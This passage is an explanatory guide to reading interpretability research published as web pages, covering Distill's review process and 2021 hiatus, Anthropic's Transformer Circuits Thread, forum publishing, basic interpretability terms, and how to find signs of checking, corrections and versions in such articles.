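# How to read lab research threads and interactive articles

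## What research threads and interactive articles are

An interactive article is a research article published as a web page with figures that respond to the reader. For example, a slider may change a setting, hovering over a dot may show the data behind it, and a menu may swap one example for another. A research thread is a growing series of these articles and shorter notes that one group publishes on a single website about one research programme. Both forms are most common in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Some of the field's most cited results exist mainly as web pages like these, on sites run by the researchers or their employer. The pages have abstracts, references and suggested citations, as journal articles do, but most were never submitted to a journal or conference.

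### Three routes to the reader

Machine learning researchers publish most of their formal work at conferences. They submit papers by a deadline, usually once a year, and the organisers send each one to several anonymous reviewers, many of whom have submitted their own papers to the same conference. This peer review happens before publication, and reviewers can recommend rejection. Conferences differ in how much of the review readers can see afterwards. NeurIPS, one of the largest, posts a short paragraph on the website OpenReview justifying each decision. Where reviews are confidential, readers learn only that the paper was accepted. The founders of the Alignment journal, a new venue for AI safety research, complain that this reduces a large amount of expert time to a single bit of information, and they call the conferences' reviewer pool restricted, rushed and weakly motivated. The founders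 have an interest in criticising the conferences, because their journal competes with them and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, but researchers at the conferences often make similar complaints.

Forum posts are published first and checked afterward. On the AI Alignment Forum, where much AI safety research circulates, members post without prior review. According to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, every post also goes automatically to LessWrong, a larger public forum that runs on the same software. Non-members wait up to three days for a decision on a post and get at least a sentence of explanation if it is rejected, but the post appears on LessWrong in the meantime, where anyone can read it and object. Readers can see all the checking in the comments and votes, and there is often very little. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, lists a technical post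 from July 2024 on its *Transformer Circuits* page with 67 points and no comments. Readers evidently liked it, but nobody can tell from the page whether any of them checked it.

On a laboratory's or project's own website, the authors or their employer decide what appears. Checking usually consists of informal review, in which the authors ask colleagues, and sometimes outside researchers, for comments before release. Distill's editors (2021), whose journal set the style for these sites, argued that this is often faster and more useful than formal review, because the authors are motivated to organise it quickly and the reviewers want to help someone they know. They have a fair point about usefulness, but a reviewer who finds a serious flaw can only give advice. Readers see only as much of the process as the authors choose to show. Sometimes the authors name just one person, as when Der, Kamath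 and Thompson (2026) credit a colleague as editor of their short note in *Circuits Updates*.

### Distill, David Ha's websites and the Transformer Circuits Thread

Shan Carter and Chris Olah, both then at Google Brain, launched Distill on 20 March 2017 in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others. Their launch announcement, *Distill* (2017), argued that existing journals and conferences could not carry interactive diagrams, so people who worked on explaining research got no academic credit for it. Michael Nielsen's own launch post, also titled *Distill* (2017), described his ideal of pages on which readers could change a model, test a hypothesis and see at once what happened. The first articles explained known ideas, such as attention (the mechanism by which a network weighs some parts of its input more than others) and the use of neural networks to generate handwriting.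 Distill was a journal with editors, outside reviewers and a registered serial number, and its author guidelines warned that an article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. In March 2020 Olah, by then at OpenAI, and his colleagues began the Circuits thread there, a series on the inner workings of image-recognition networks that ran until April 2021. The volunteer editors suspended the journal that July and have not reopened it.

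David Ha, a machine learning researcher, had meanwhile shown that people could publish such a page without a journal. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a video game's environment, let an agent practise entirely inside the imitation, and then transferred what the agent had learned to the real game. They put an interactive version on its own website, which Ha made with Distill's free template and hosted on GitHub, a service for sharing code. Distill's editors later recommended this approach, partly because authors from several institutions can share credit more easily on a standalone site than on one company's blog. Ha's site also had a public page for questions and comments. *World Models Experiments* (2018), a follow-up post with instructions for reproducing the results, links to that discussion and to two independent implementations, one of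 which reproduced part of the car-racing experiment.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opened the *Transformer Circuits Thread* in December 2021, after Olah and others from the Circuits thread had moved there. (A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models.) On the site's front page, the team writes that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill and that, with Distill on hiatus, it was following Ha's approach of "simply creating websites". The early articles analyzed toy models. By May 2024 the team was reporting on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product, and in March 2025 it published two long articles that trace the steps Claude models take to reach an answer. The team has continued publishing since. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the site's announcements, lists six items between April and July 2026,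 from monthly notes to full-length papers.

Other groups now publish in a similar way. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, on the research page of the interpretability company Goodfire, includes an interactive diagram made with Anthropic's open-source software. Neuronpedia hosts interactive tools for looking inside models, and in the first half of 2026 it announced new collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on its blog. Two posts from Anthropic's separate alignment blog also appeared in the Thread's feed in 2025.

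### The basic vocabulary

One example can explain most of the terms in these articles. When GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, is given the words "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it has to supply two more digits. A sensible continuation is a number above 11. *Interpretability* researchers study what happens inside the network to make it favour such numbers.

A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside the network that researchers interpret as representing something. Goodfire found one, about two thirds of the way through the network, that becomes active on the later years in passages full of dates, even when one of the dates is in Roman numerals. Such an interpretation can be incomplete. When the same team measured how this feature affects the model's output, it promoted high numbers more or less regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after a war that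 began in 1790. The team could not fully explain the mismatch.

A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections between them that carry out a computation. The features need not come from any special method, and researchers often use single neurons, the network's basic units. For the war sentence, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien showed in 2023 that certain neurons in GPT-2 Small work together to make the model less likely to predict years before the starting year and more likely to predict years after it.

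Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to get around this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train to rewrite the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the original activity from that list. Each position in the list is a candidate feature. Der and colleagues looked at a chat in which an assistant gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9 (the answer is 88). An ordinary sparse autoencoder, which reads one fragment of text at a time, mostly found features for digits and arithmetic. They trained a second one on the average activity over a whole turn of conversation, and its most active feature related to wrong answers in number puzzles.

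An *intervention* changes something inside the model to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. If the neurons that Hanna's team found do the comparing, switching them off should make the model more likely to give the war an end date before its start date. If the output stays the same, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

A *null baseline* applies the same method where there should be nothing to find. For example, researchers train small classifiers called probes to read information such as grammar out of a network's activity. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?*, a short history of the field, that many poorly designed probes appeared to extract more from random numbers than from the trained network. Without that comparison, a probe's high score was almost no evidence of what the network had learned.

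### Two communities

Most of the people who first ran into the trouble with probes were academics in natural language processing (NLP), the study of computers and human language. They had been publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks since about 2016. Their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, took place in 2018, and ACL, the field's main conference, gave the subject its own track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe compare this history with that of Olah's circle, which started out in computer vision. There, explaining a network usually meant saliency, or highlighting the pixels that most affected its answer. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency. The programme was new in computer vision, but it was much less new when the group turned to language models in 2021, because NLP researchers were already studying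 the same kinds of components with similar aims.

The two groups then had little contact. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until the middle of 2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops, and some of them opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many academics did not know this work existed, and the newcomers may have read the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Once the groups noticed each other, the academics complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing work. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading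 figure among the newcomers, credited the technique to a paper from that year, but two teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that culture separates the communities far more than method does. The communities do differ somewhat in taste. The academics draw more on linguistics and formal language theory, the newcomers draw more on circuits and on how abilities emerge during training, and the two prefer different venues. Strictly, the word "mechanistic" requires a claim about causes inside the network, but many authors now use it for any inspection of a model's internals, and others use it for whatever the newcomers produce. An article with "mechanistic" in its title therefore does not necessarily contain an intervention.

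The argument is partly circular. Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose own earlier papers belong to the academic side, assign each paper to a community by its lead authors' background and contacts, so background and contacts unsurprisingly divide the two. The evidence that the methods overlap does not depend on this sorting. That evidence matters most to someone reading a laboratory's website, because an idea that looks original there may have an older academic version under another name.

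### Where the routes overlap

The same research can be published in several forms. *World Models* appeared in March 2018 as a website and as a preprint on arXiv. A preprint is a PDF that authors post on a public server without peer review. Later that year, the work appeared at NeurIPS as *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), and the abstract of that paper points readers to the interactive version. The NeurIPS reviewers assessed the conference paper, so their approval does not automatically extend to everything on the website.

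The same method can also appear in both a Thread article and a conference paper. Anthropic published its first long article on sparse autoencoders in the Thread in October 2023, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published a peer-reviewed paper on the same basic method at ICLR, another large conference, in 2024. Forum users link to Thread articles, try to replicate them and debate them. Distill turned away articles that closely resembled work published elsewhere, because its editors did not want the journal to look like a home for blog posts that accompany preprints. Self-published sites have no such rule, and a Thread article may or may not have a copy on arXiv. A former member of Anthropic's team says in a GreaterWrong comment that the web pages contain many extra results, so a reader who has only the PDF may be missing some of the evidence.

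## How Distill reviewed articles, and why it stopped

Unlike most self-published pages, interactive articles in Distill had an editor who could reject them and reviews that anyone can read. This took more volunteer work than the editors could sustain, and Distill stopped in July 2021. By then the editors had also concluded that most interactive articles do not need a journal. Their reasons matter beyond Distill because several people who wrote for it later published on sites with no journal behind them.

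### From submission to publication

Authors wrote a Distill article as a web page and kept its files in a GitHub repository, which records every change. They could keep the repository private during review and share it only with Distill's reviewers. Distill's software rebuilt the page at a password-protected address after each change, so authors could send colleagues a link to the current draft for early comments.

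Reviewers and authors then held their discussion in the repository's issue tracker, a list of threads that programmers normally use to report bugs. When the editors published an article, they made its repository public, reviews included, and moved it to Distill's own GitHub account. Distill's editors (2018) give the example of Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a technique that speeds up the training of a network by carrying part of each step over into the next. Anyone can read the article's early drafts and the exchange with the reviewers. When an article was rejected, its authors chose whether to release the reviews, so the public record mostly covers accepted articles. The Journal of Open Source Software also conducts all its peer review in GitHub's issue tracker, according to its *Editorial Guide*.

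Distill reviewed its earliest articles informally, with no written policy. Its first policy promised authors mentoring from the editors. In August 2018 the editors replaced it with a more conventional one, and from then on considered only complete articles and judged them as submitted. An editor first took roughly one to four weeks to decide whether a submission looked suitable. The editor then chose outside reviewers, and this stage took about one to three months, depending heavily on how quickly the authors responded. After publication, any reader could open an issue, and if the authors ignored a serious one, Distill could display it in the article's margin.

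Reviewers used a form, the Distill Reviewer Worksheet, to give each article eleven scores from 1 to 5. One score was for the significance of the contribution, five were for communication, including the structure, writing and diagrams, and five were for scientific integrity. The integrity scores covered whether the evidence supported the claims, whether the authors examined the limitations critically, how easily someone else could replicate or falsify the results, whether the article cited relevant work, and how honest it was overall. Reviewers also considered how easily a lay person would understand the limitations. They could accept conjecture if the authors clearly labelled it. The form gives no weights or pass mark. Readers can ask the same integrity questions about any unreviewed article.

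Editors could not handle their own articles or any others they could not judge objectively. For these, they appointed an acting editor from the research community who was independent of the authors, and named that person in the public review log. In 2018 the editors wrote that conflicts of interest had become common because few people could write or edit such articles, and they knew each other. Until then, the editors had gone to the journal's steering committee each time to find someone independent.

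### What the standards cost

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers, attracted over a million unique readers, and averaged 23 Google Scholar citations per paper. The editors noted that this average would place Distill in the top 2 per cent of indexed journals, but conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential work. One or two popular articles could also account for most of the roughly 276 citations that the average implies.

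Several articles came with notebooks, documents of runnable code that open in a browser, so readers could reproduce a diagram and then change the experiment. More than 6,000 readers opened one, about 3 per cent of those who viewed these articles. The editors were pleased, and 6,000 is a lot by the standards of academic papers.

Few researchers could also design diagrams, so the editors helped them. In 2018 they estimated that this took as much as 20 to 80 hours per article, on top of their normal jobs. For 12 articles, that is 240 to 960 volunteer hours, or 6 to 24 40-hour weeks. This is an upper bound on the mentoring behind the published articles, because not every article needed so much help. It excludes the editors' other work, such as reading submissions they later rejected, maintaining the software and writing their own articles. They were also behind on judging their prize for clear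 explanations, which had drawn 59 entries, some of them lecture series many hours long. They admitted that some authors had meanwhile had a "slow and indecisive" review.

Distill articles demanded a lot of work from authors too. Sam Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, describes writing an article for Distill on how a learning program can estimate the value of its situation. He had to delete everything and start again a couple of times. He advises authors to expect both the writing and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper. He still recommends the experience, largely because the editors spent so much time teaching him. The 2018 policy had removed mentoring well before his account, so the editors evidently kept mentoring anyway. In 2021, they said that they had cut back over the years but that every article still required significant work.

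### The hiatus statement of July 2021

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. Greydanus, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and Janelle Tam drafted the statement, which is unusually frank for a journal's notice to its readers. It begins with two beliefs that the editors no longer held.

Distill's editors launched the journal believing it could win academic credit for explanations and interactive articles. After four years, they thought it made little difference, because open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared and the journal didn't persuade conservative ones. They had also believed that authors lacked a place to publish such work, but now thought the main obstacles were the effort involved and the rare combination of scientific and design skill required.

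The statement gives no data for either conclusion. The second fits Distill's output, since the journal received few publishable articles over the years. But the low volume was partly the editors' choice. They warned authors that they had to reject many articles, including good ones, and they refused work that closely resembled something published elsewhere. The first conclusion is harder to test because nobody can observe how a hiring committee would have treated the same article without the journal's name on it.

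In *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), Hamidah Oderinwale still argues for institutional recognition. She thinks academics are too busy for work that does not advance their careers, so a journal like Distill will mainly attract people outside universities unless institutions start to reward explanation. She wants funders to support it, and she praises Distill for registering its articles with permanent identifiers, which make web pages easier to find and cite. She and the editors both think the journal failed to change the institutions, but she wants to change them in other ways, whereas the editors concluded that authors could do without the journal.

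If Distill's status as a journal achieved little, its value must have come from elsewhere. The editors list mentoring, the free template for web articles, articles by people involved in Distill, and the encouragement and community it gave authors. They argue that being a journal got in the way of several of these.

The conflict between helping authors and judging their work was clearest in mentoring. A good mentor chooses people with similar interests, takes on only as many as they can help, and starts early, but a journal editor gets whoever submits, usually after the authors have settled the article's basic structure. The editor also has to decide whether to accept the article. Distill's editors championed authors they might have to reject, which was hard on both sides. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the authors offered co-authorship. That would have been fair credit, but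 a co-author cannot judge the article independently. Handing the decision to another editor removed the formal conflict of interest, but people already criticised Distill for publishing its own editors.

That criticism had some basis. Distill's list of articles has 30 entries, not counting the two editorials, and at least one of the founding editors, Shan Carter and Chris Olah, wrote or co-wrote 13 of them. Eight of those were among the 12 that appeared before the August 2018 update, and five were among the 18 after it. The count is rough, because a thread of many articles appears as a single entry and other authors may have been editors at some point. Arvind Satyanarayan, for example, co-wrote an article with Carter and Olah before he became an editor in 2018. According to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*, the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen also called the launch overhyped and noted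 that most of the authors worked at Google.

The editors argued that few people were interested in making such articles, so a good share of the authors would inevitably be the people running the journal. They added that each article had taken an immense amount of work and given readers something for free. They suspected that there were many happy readers for every critic, and they regretted having held back several editors' articles to avoid the appearance of corruption. The explanation is plausible, and the falling share of editors' articles suggests that the journal was slowly outgrowing the problem. But the public review logs are much better evidence than the size of the audience of whether acting editors went easy on their colleagues. Publishing on a personal website removes the suspicion, because nobody claims that an independent person accepted the article, but readers also lose that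 independent decision.

The editors also blamed these conflicts for the burnout several of them suffered. They wanted to mentor people they also had to reject, and to write for a journal that was supposed to be independent of them. Their standards made the burnout worse. Volunteers often spent 50 hours or more improving an early submission, about as much work as writing a short article. They never settled how much help they owed an author, and felt they were always falling short.

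The effects of the conflicts are hard to separate from those of the workload. People with full-time research jobs who do 50 hours of unpaid editing on an article may burn out under any structure. But the editors had described most of the same problems in 2018, including the "paralyzing dual roles", and had tried to fix them by changing the policy and planning to recruit more editors. The problems remained three years later. This is fairly good evidence that rewriting the rules was not enough, but only weak evidence that a journal cannot work, since the editors never fully gave up mentoring.

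The editors gave two further reasons to stop. They were tired and had let the review become slow and ordinary, and they were no longer sure it was worth the authors' time. They also thought a half-active Distill might discourage others from starting something better, while people in machine learning kept citing it as a model that its own editors no longer believed in. They considered handing the journal to successors, but they valued its "weird and idiosyncratic vision" and chose to preserve it as it was rather than dilute it.

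### The case for publishing without a journal

The editors thought most articles should be self-published in future, with journals or something like them keeping a role in a few cases. They pointed to physics, where researchers in many areas publish mainly by posting papers on arXiv. Self-publishing lets authors move fast, work outside a journal's scope, and use whatever format suits the work.

The editors granted that peer review can protect readers from misinformation and irreproducible results, and can save researchers time by filtering out papers that are not worth reading. It may give junior researchers comments they would not get otherwise, and it makes rival groups engage with each other's criticism. Double-blind review may also make the process fairer. But the editors doubted that journal-led review was the best way to get these benefits, given the burden on everyone involved.

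Distill's editors mainly argued that informal review is quicker and more helpful because authors run it. In formal review, authors have the most at stake and the least control, while journal editors and overworked reviewers have little reason to hurry. Distill's editors also questioned how many errors formal review catches. For every paper on a subject like COVID, where the public has a strong interest in avoiding misinformation, they saw thousands read only by a handful of specialists, who would also be the reviewers. They wanted the community to save its effort for important or disputed papers. They had seen this work with Distill's discussion articles, such as the 2019 exchange on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network). Reviewers put in far more effort when they thought the paper mattered and when their comments would count as a scientific contribution.

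The editors base all of this on their own experience, and they say "we suspect" at several of the important steps. They don't compare the errors that survive formal review with those that survive informal review. Researchers' experiences also differ. In the comments on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a forum post, someone with several peer-reviewed physics papers recalls that the only useful thing a reviewer ever did was point out a typo in an equation. Another contributor says that work posted only on arXiv or the Alignment Forum can struggle to get any deep feedback.

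The bigger weakness is that authors choose the reviewers. They will tend to ask people who share their assumptions and want to stay on good terms with them. Comments from someone who thinks differently are uncomfortable and take a lot of work to address, so authors probably ask for fewer of them than they should. Apparently for this reason, the founders of the new Alignment Journal let authors suggest reviewers, but an editor will typically invite no more than one of them. The founders also say that work with only informal review rarely gets deep expert attention unless it is very popular. This counts against the plan to concentrate on important papers, because readers often cannot tell which papers are important, or wrong, until someone has examined them closely.

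Informal review can improve an article, but it gives outsiders only weak evidence that the article is correct, because the authors decide how much of the process to show. Distill, by contrast, showed the reviews of every article it published in a public issue tracker. The editors' case was also strongest for papers with a few expert readers who could judge the work themselves. It is weaker for an article about a widely used commercial model, because its readers include journalists and policymakers who can't judge the work.

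### Would paid editors have saved it?

One reply to the statement is that Distill needed at least two full-time editors and money to pay them. On this view, part-time editors could not have solved the problem by delegating to junior people, because teaching them the skill and taste required takes longer than doing the work yourself, at least for the first six months or so.

The 2018 figures give this some support. The first 12 articles appeared over about two years, so even 24 working weeks of mentoring would have filled only about a quarter of one full-time job. Two paid editors could have covered that and much of the work the figure leaves out. One could also have mentored an author while the other decided whether to accept the article. Finding suitable editors would have been harder, since a researcher who can both check the science and design the diagrams usually has better-paid work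 and would rather do research than run a journal. Oderinwale says each article was produced by a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. She thinks few others copied Distill because its small team never made its methods easy enough to reuse. She would rather reduce the work by building a stock of interactive explanations that authors can embed in their own papers.

While Distill was still running, Kent Anderson of The Scholarly Kitchen urged it to add an editorial board and a management layer if it wanted to be a true academic journal, according to Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning. Downes replied that people already took Distill seriously and that the publishers needed to adapt instead. Neither was discussing burnout, but managers might have set the limits on editors' time that the volunteers never did.

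Volunteers can keep a journal going if they take on less work. A commenter on MacKinlay and Riedel's *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), which announced the Alignment Journal, cites Quantum, a physics journal that has run for ten years on volunteer effort and fees of about $700, which it readily waives. The commenter reviews for Quantum and finds the papers it sends to reviewers to be of reasonable quality. Quantum works on top of arXiv, so authors submit finished papers and nobody has to build diagrams for them. This supports the Distill editors' view that their journal became unsustainable because of its standard of presentation and the help authors needed to meet it.

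The Alignment Journal's founders write that the "Distill post-mortem is well taken," and they do not plan to support interactive content because they consider the benefit modest and the effort large. They have philanthropic funding for the first year, a software lead and a head of operations. They plan to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, but wrote in April 2026 that they were not paying editors, so the journal will not really test whether paid editors would have saved Distill. It will not replace Distill for interpretability research either, because it expects to decline without review interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. That would probably exclude much of what Distill published about image-recognition networks.

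### The journal and its template since 2021

The hiatus did not affect papers already under review. Two introductions to graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks, appeared after the notice and are still the most recent entries on Distill's list. Distill now calls the hiatus indefinite on its submissions page. The old articles remain online. In 2025, Oderinwale still could not find a successor to the journal.

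The template has done much better. The editors suggested that authors keep using it and either publish the results themselves or send them to VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation and AI. Many authors outside the journal were already using it, and it has become a standard option in software for building academic websites. *a distill-style blog post*, on the website of Caltech's Hay Lab, is a sample page that shows authors how to add equations, citations and footnotes in the journal's style. Anyone who fills in the sample can produce a page that looks like a Distill article, even if no editor or reviewer has seen it.

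## Finding out what kind of page it is and who checked it

A reader cannot judge the status of a web article from its appearance, because a week's experiment can look exactly like a two-year project. Authors usually say what kind of work it is near the top of the page or on the index that links to it, so a careful reading starts there.

### The terms of Distill's Circuits thread

In 2020, Distill's Circuits thread was unusually explicit about what kind of publication it was. The organisers planned to go through InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. Short papers on single circuits seemed to suit the plan, but the topic was small and odd by the standards of machine learning papers. Distill therefore invited a series of short articles, mixed with critical commentary by experts in neighbouring fields. It asked readers to treat all of it as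 early-stage exploratory research, which the organisers expected to be less finished than a full Distill paper. They called the format an experiment that might turn out to be terrible, and planned to try two threads before judging it.

The thread also had a different way of accepting articles. Under Distill's ordinary policy, an editor chose outside reviewers. In the thread, anyone could suggest an article in an open chat channel, and the previous authors decided whether to include it. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. The previous authors knew the subject well enough to spot a mislabelled neuron, but they had already committed to the approach. The first article did raise the question of whether it makes sense to study single neurons at all, though its authors plainly hoped that it does.

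Outside experts were supposed to raise doubts about the work. The thread's index lists nine articles and no separate commentary, though it still has a notice to expect critical comments from experts. Inviting critics is a good sign, but readers should check whether any accepted.

### Papers, notes and updates on the Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic publishes work of very different standing on one site. By 6 July 2026 its feed had 55 entries, including full papers, short notes, software, recorded talks and a set of exercises. On the older front page, the long articles of December 2021 and March 2022 are labelled "paper", and other early entries have labels such as "note" or "infrastructure". No entry after March 2022 has a label.

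For later entries, the one-line descriptions are the best guide. The team describes two entries as informal notes, and four from October 2024 to February 2025 as preliminary notes. It introduces an essay on qualitative research as "some opinionated thoughts". Descriptions of recent full papers tend to state a result and often begin with "We find". A few descriptions don't help. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, from August 2025, is described only as "When transcoders go awry" (a transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder). In such cases the reader has to open the article and read its introduction.

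The largest group is *Circuits Updates*, with 19 entries from May 2023 to June 2026. The team calls these updates monthly, but they have appeared about once every two months. Issues from January 2024 to June 2026 open with the same request to treat the results like a colleague's few minutes of remarks at a lab meeting, and to expect less from them than from a mature paper. Some of the ideas may grow into papers, and others are minor points that the team will probably never write up.

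A single issue can contain very different kinds of items. The April 2024 issue includes job advertisements, a detailed recipe for training sparse autoencoders, an essay on an abandoned theory of heat, and summaries of other groups' papers. The experiments also differ in how much their authors claim. Jack Lindsey tested whether changing a feature affects a model's output more than other changes of similar size, and called his results preliminary but generally supportive. Chris Olah and three colleagues describe a new training method that they had tried only briefly. They thought the resulting features looked about as good as the usual ones at first glance, but did not think this settled anything. Each item has its own authors, so a reader should judge and cite the item rather than write "Anthropic found in April 2024", which would be misleading for most of them.

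### Where signs of checking appear

Most evidence of checking is at the end of an article, where many readers never look. The acknowledgements list people who commented on drafts. The author contributions list who ran the experiments, built the tools and wrote the text, which shows whether several people handled the data or only one. Some articles also include comments by outsiders, replications, a change log, or links to code and data. Code and data allow others to check the work, but they don't show that anyone has done so.

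*Circuits Updates* has a smaller sign of checking, the words "edited by" after the authors' names. The editors are evidently teammates who take turns. In the July 2024 issue, Adam Jermyn edited three items by Olah, and Olah edited one that Jermyn had co-written. Joshua Batson edited an item he had co-written himself. In May 2026 Harish Kamath edited a note co-written by Nicholas Turner, and a month later Turner edited the note on sparse autoencoders by Der and colleagues, including Kamath. A teammate can catch unclear writing and many technical mistakes, but the byline does not show whether the editor examined the data or could have stopped the item from appearing.

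### An early paper with outside comments

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is about how language models use earlier text to predict what comes next. It focuses on induction heads, components that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. The paper's hypothesis is that these heads account for most learning from context, even in large models.

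Anthropic's index describes "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" as an exploration of a hypothesis, and the article's introduction calls the evidence preliminary and indirect. In a table, the authors rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small, simplified models, but only medium and correlational in large ones. They wanted researchers to get used to reporting suggestive evidence before it is conclusive. Someone who cites the article as proof of how large models learn from context is therefore claiming more than its authors did.

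"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes a section of comments and replications, modelled on the Circuits thread and Distill's discussion articles. The authors invited several outside researchers who were also studying induction heads to comment, and published comments from two of them.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, reported that his group had reliably found induction heads in small two-layer models. To test how well simple rules describe these heads, the group measured how much worse a model's predictions became without a particular head, then how much of that loss was recovered when a rule replaced the head's behaviour. An induction head works with an earlier head that always looks at the previous word, and the rule for that earlier head recovered 99 per cent of the loss. For the induction head itself, a simple rule recovered about 65 per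 cent and a more elaborate one added another 10 points, leaving roughly a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the authors' definition to publicly available models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. He also disagreed with their speculation on a side question, how much text a model must see at once before induction heads form. He thought the answer depended mainly on the training data.

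These comments are good evidence that induction heads exist outside Anthropic's models and work roughly as described. Neither commentator tested whether induction heads account for most of the learning from context in large models, which is the article's main hypothesis and the part with the weakest evidence.

The acknowledgements are less informative. Olsson and colleagues thank 14 people for detailed correspondence and another 31 for support, comments or background conversations, but don't say which of the 31 had read a draft. One of the 31, Liane Lovitt, is also an author. The author contributions are more useful. Catherine Olsson did most of the research, with Olah as her mentor, and she, Olah and Neel Nanda wrote the tests that score how closely a head behaves like an induction head. So the people arguing for the hypothesis also built the main measuring instrument. This is normal in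 research, but it makes Lieberum's use of the definition on other models more valuable.

### A recent paper with a separate commentary

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) built a tool that estimates which words any given internal state makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later. They argue that a small set of word-like patterns, the "J-space", works somewhat like the contents of conscious thought in people, because the model can report these patterns, hold on to them and reason with them. They explicitly take no position on whether the model has experiences.

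They disclose more about checking than the 2022 authors did. They say that Thomas Conerly, Eric Easley and Adam Jermyn helped review the article. At least Conerly and Jermyn have written for the Thread, so the review was partly internal. They also thank 23 others, including philosophers, neuroscientists and interpretability researchers, for feedback on earlier versions. They released code and experiment prompts so that others can repeat the work.

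Anthropic also invited commentary from outside experts and published it separately as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It contains three pieces by seven people, including Dehaene and Naccache, and all seven are among the 23. Nanda's piece includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an openly available model.

The first piece shows informal review changing an article. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work, exchanged comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the authors, in late May and early June 2026. The article was still changing then, partly in response to their questions. The two neuroscientists italicized their remarks on findings that arrived after their first draft.

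For example, the commentators' theory predicts that information enters conscious thought abruptly, and the draft had not shown this for the J-space. In italics, they add that new analyses show a quick switch to one reading when the evidence is ambiguous. They also thought that 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot, since people can hold only three or four. Later analyses suggested that many of these concepts overlap, and that the J-space holds about six distinct ideas. In both cases, the commentators raised a specific doubt and the authors responded with a new analysis, which is much stronger evidence of checking than a name in the acknowledgements.

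The commentators still had their own interests. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, and it favours the theory they have spent decades developing. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic's, which makes his replication more convincing. But he also co-wrote the 2022 paper on induction heads, so he knows the Thread's style of research first-hand and presumably finds it worthwhile. Anthropic presents the commentaries as independent perspectives, which is fair in that the writers do not work there. But all of them already knew the ideas, and Anthropic, the authors' employer, chose them.

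Anthropic's summary of the work on its main website is another kind of page. According to the summary, Claude still interacted normally when researchers prevented it from using the J-space, but it "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". In the article, Gurnee and colleagues write that the model "struggles to perform more complex forms of internal reasoning". The article's wording is weaker and more precise, so it is the better one to quote.

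### What a reader cannot see

Both sets of authors write that they invited "several" outsiders to comment, but they do not publish the list of invitations, so readers can't tell how many people declined. The two comments that appeared in 2022 could have come from everyone invited, or from two people out of ten. Those who did not contribute may have been busy, or they may have been unimpressed and too polite to say so in public.

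Sixteen of the 23 people thanked in 2026 have no published commentary. They may have read the whole draft or a single section, and some may have told the authors that the comparison with consciousness was a mistake. Authors normally thank people for feedback whether or not they agree with it. The final text doesn't show which changes came from objections, and it usually leaves out objections that the authors rejected. Readers know about the exchange with Dehaene and Naccache only because they pointed it out.

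On a site without public review logs like Distill's, the best substitute is a signed comment that names a specific weakness.

### Corrections and versions

Web articles can change after publication, and authors differ in how they record the changes. In the January 2025 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Conerly and colleagues describe how to train a sparse autoencoder, starting from random numbers within a certain range. In a correction under their names, they write that an earlier version gave the limit of this range as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of values the autoencoder reads in. For n = 10,000, anyone who copied the earlier version would have used a limit of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, a hundred times too small. The correction has no date, so someone who used the recipe in early 2025 cannot tell from it which version they read.

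The 2022 paper has a change log near the end for this purpose. Many corrections are harder to find because they appear on another page, sometimes one of lower status than the paper they correct. The July 2024 issue has three examples:

- Olah conceded that the definition of a "linear representation" in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper, had mixed up two different claims. He added that the team had promised an appendix on a related question and never published it.
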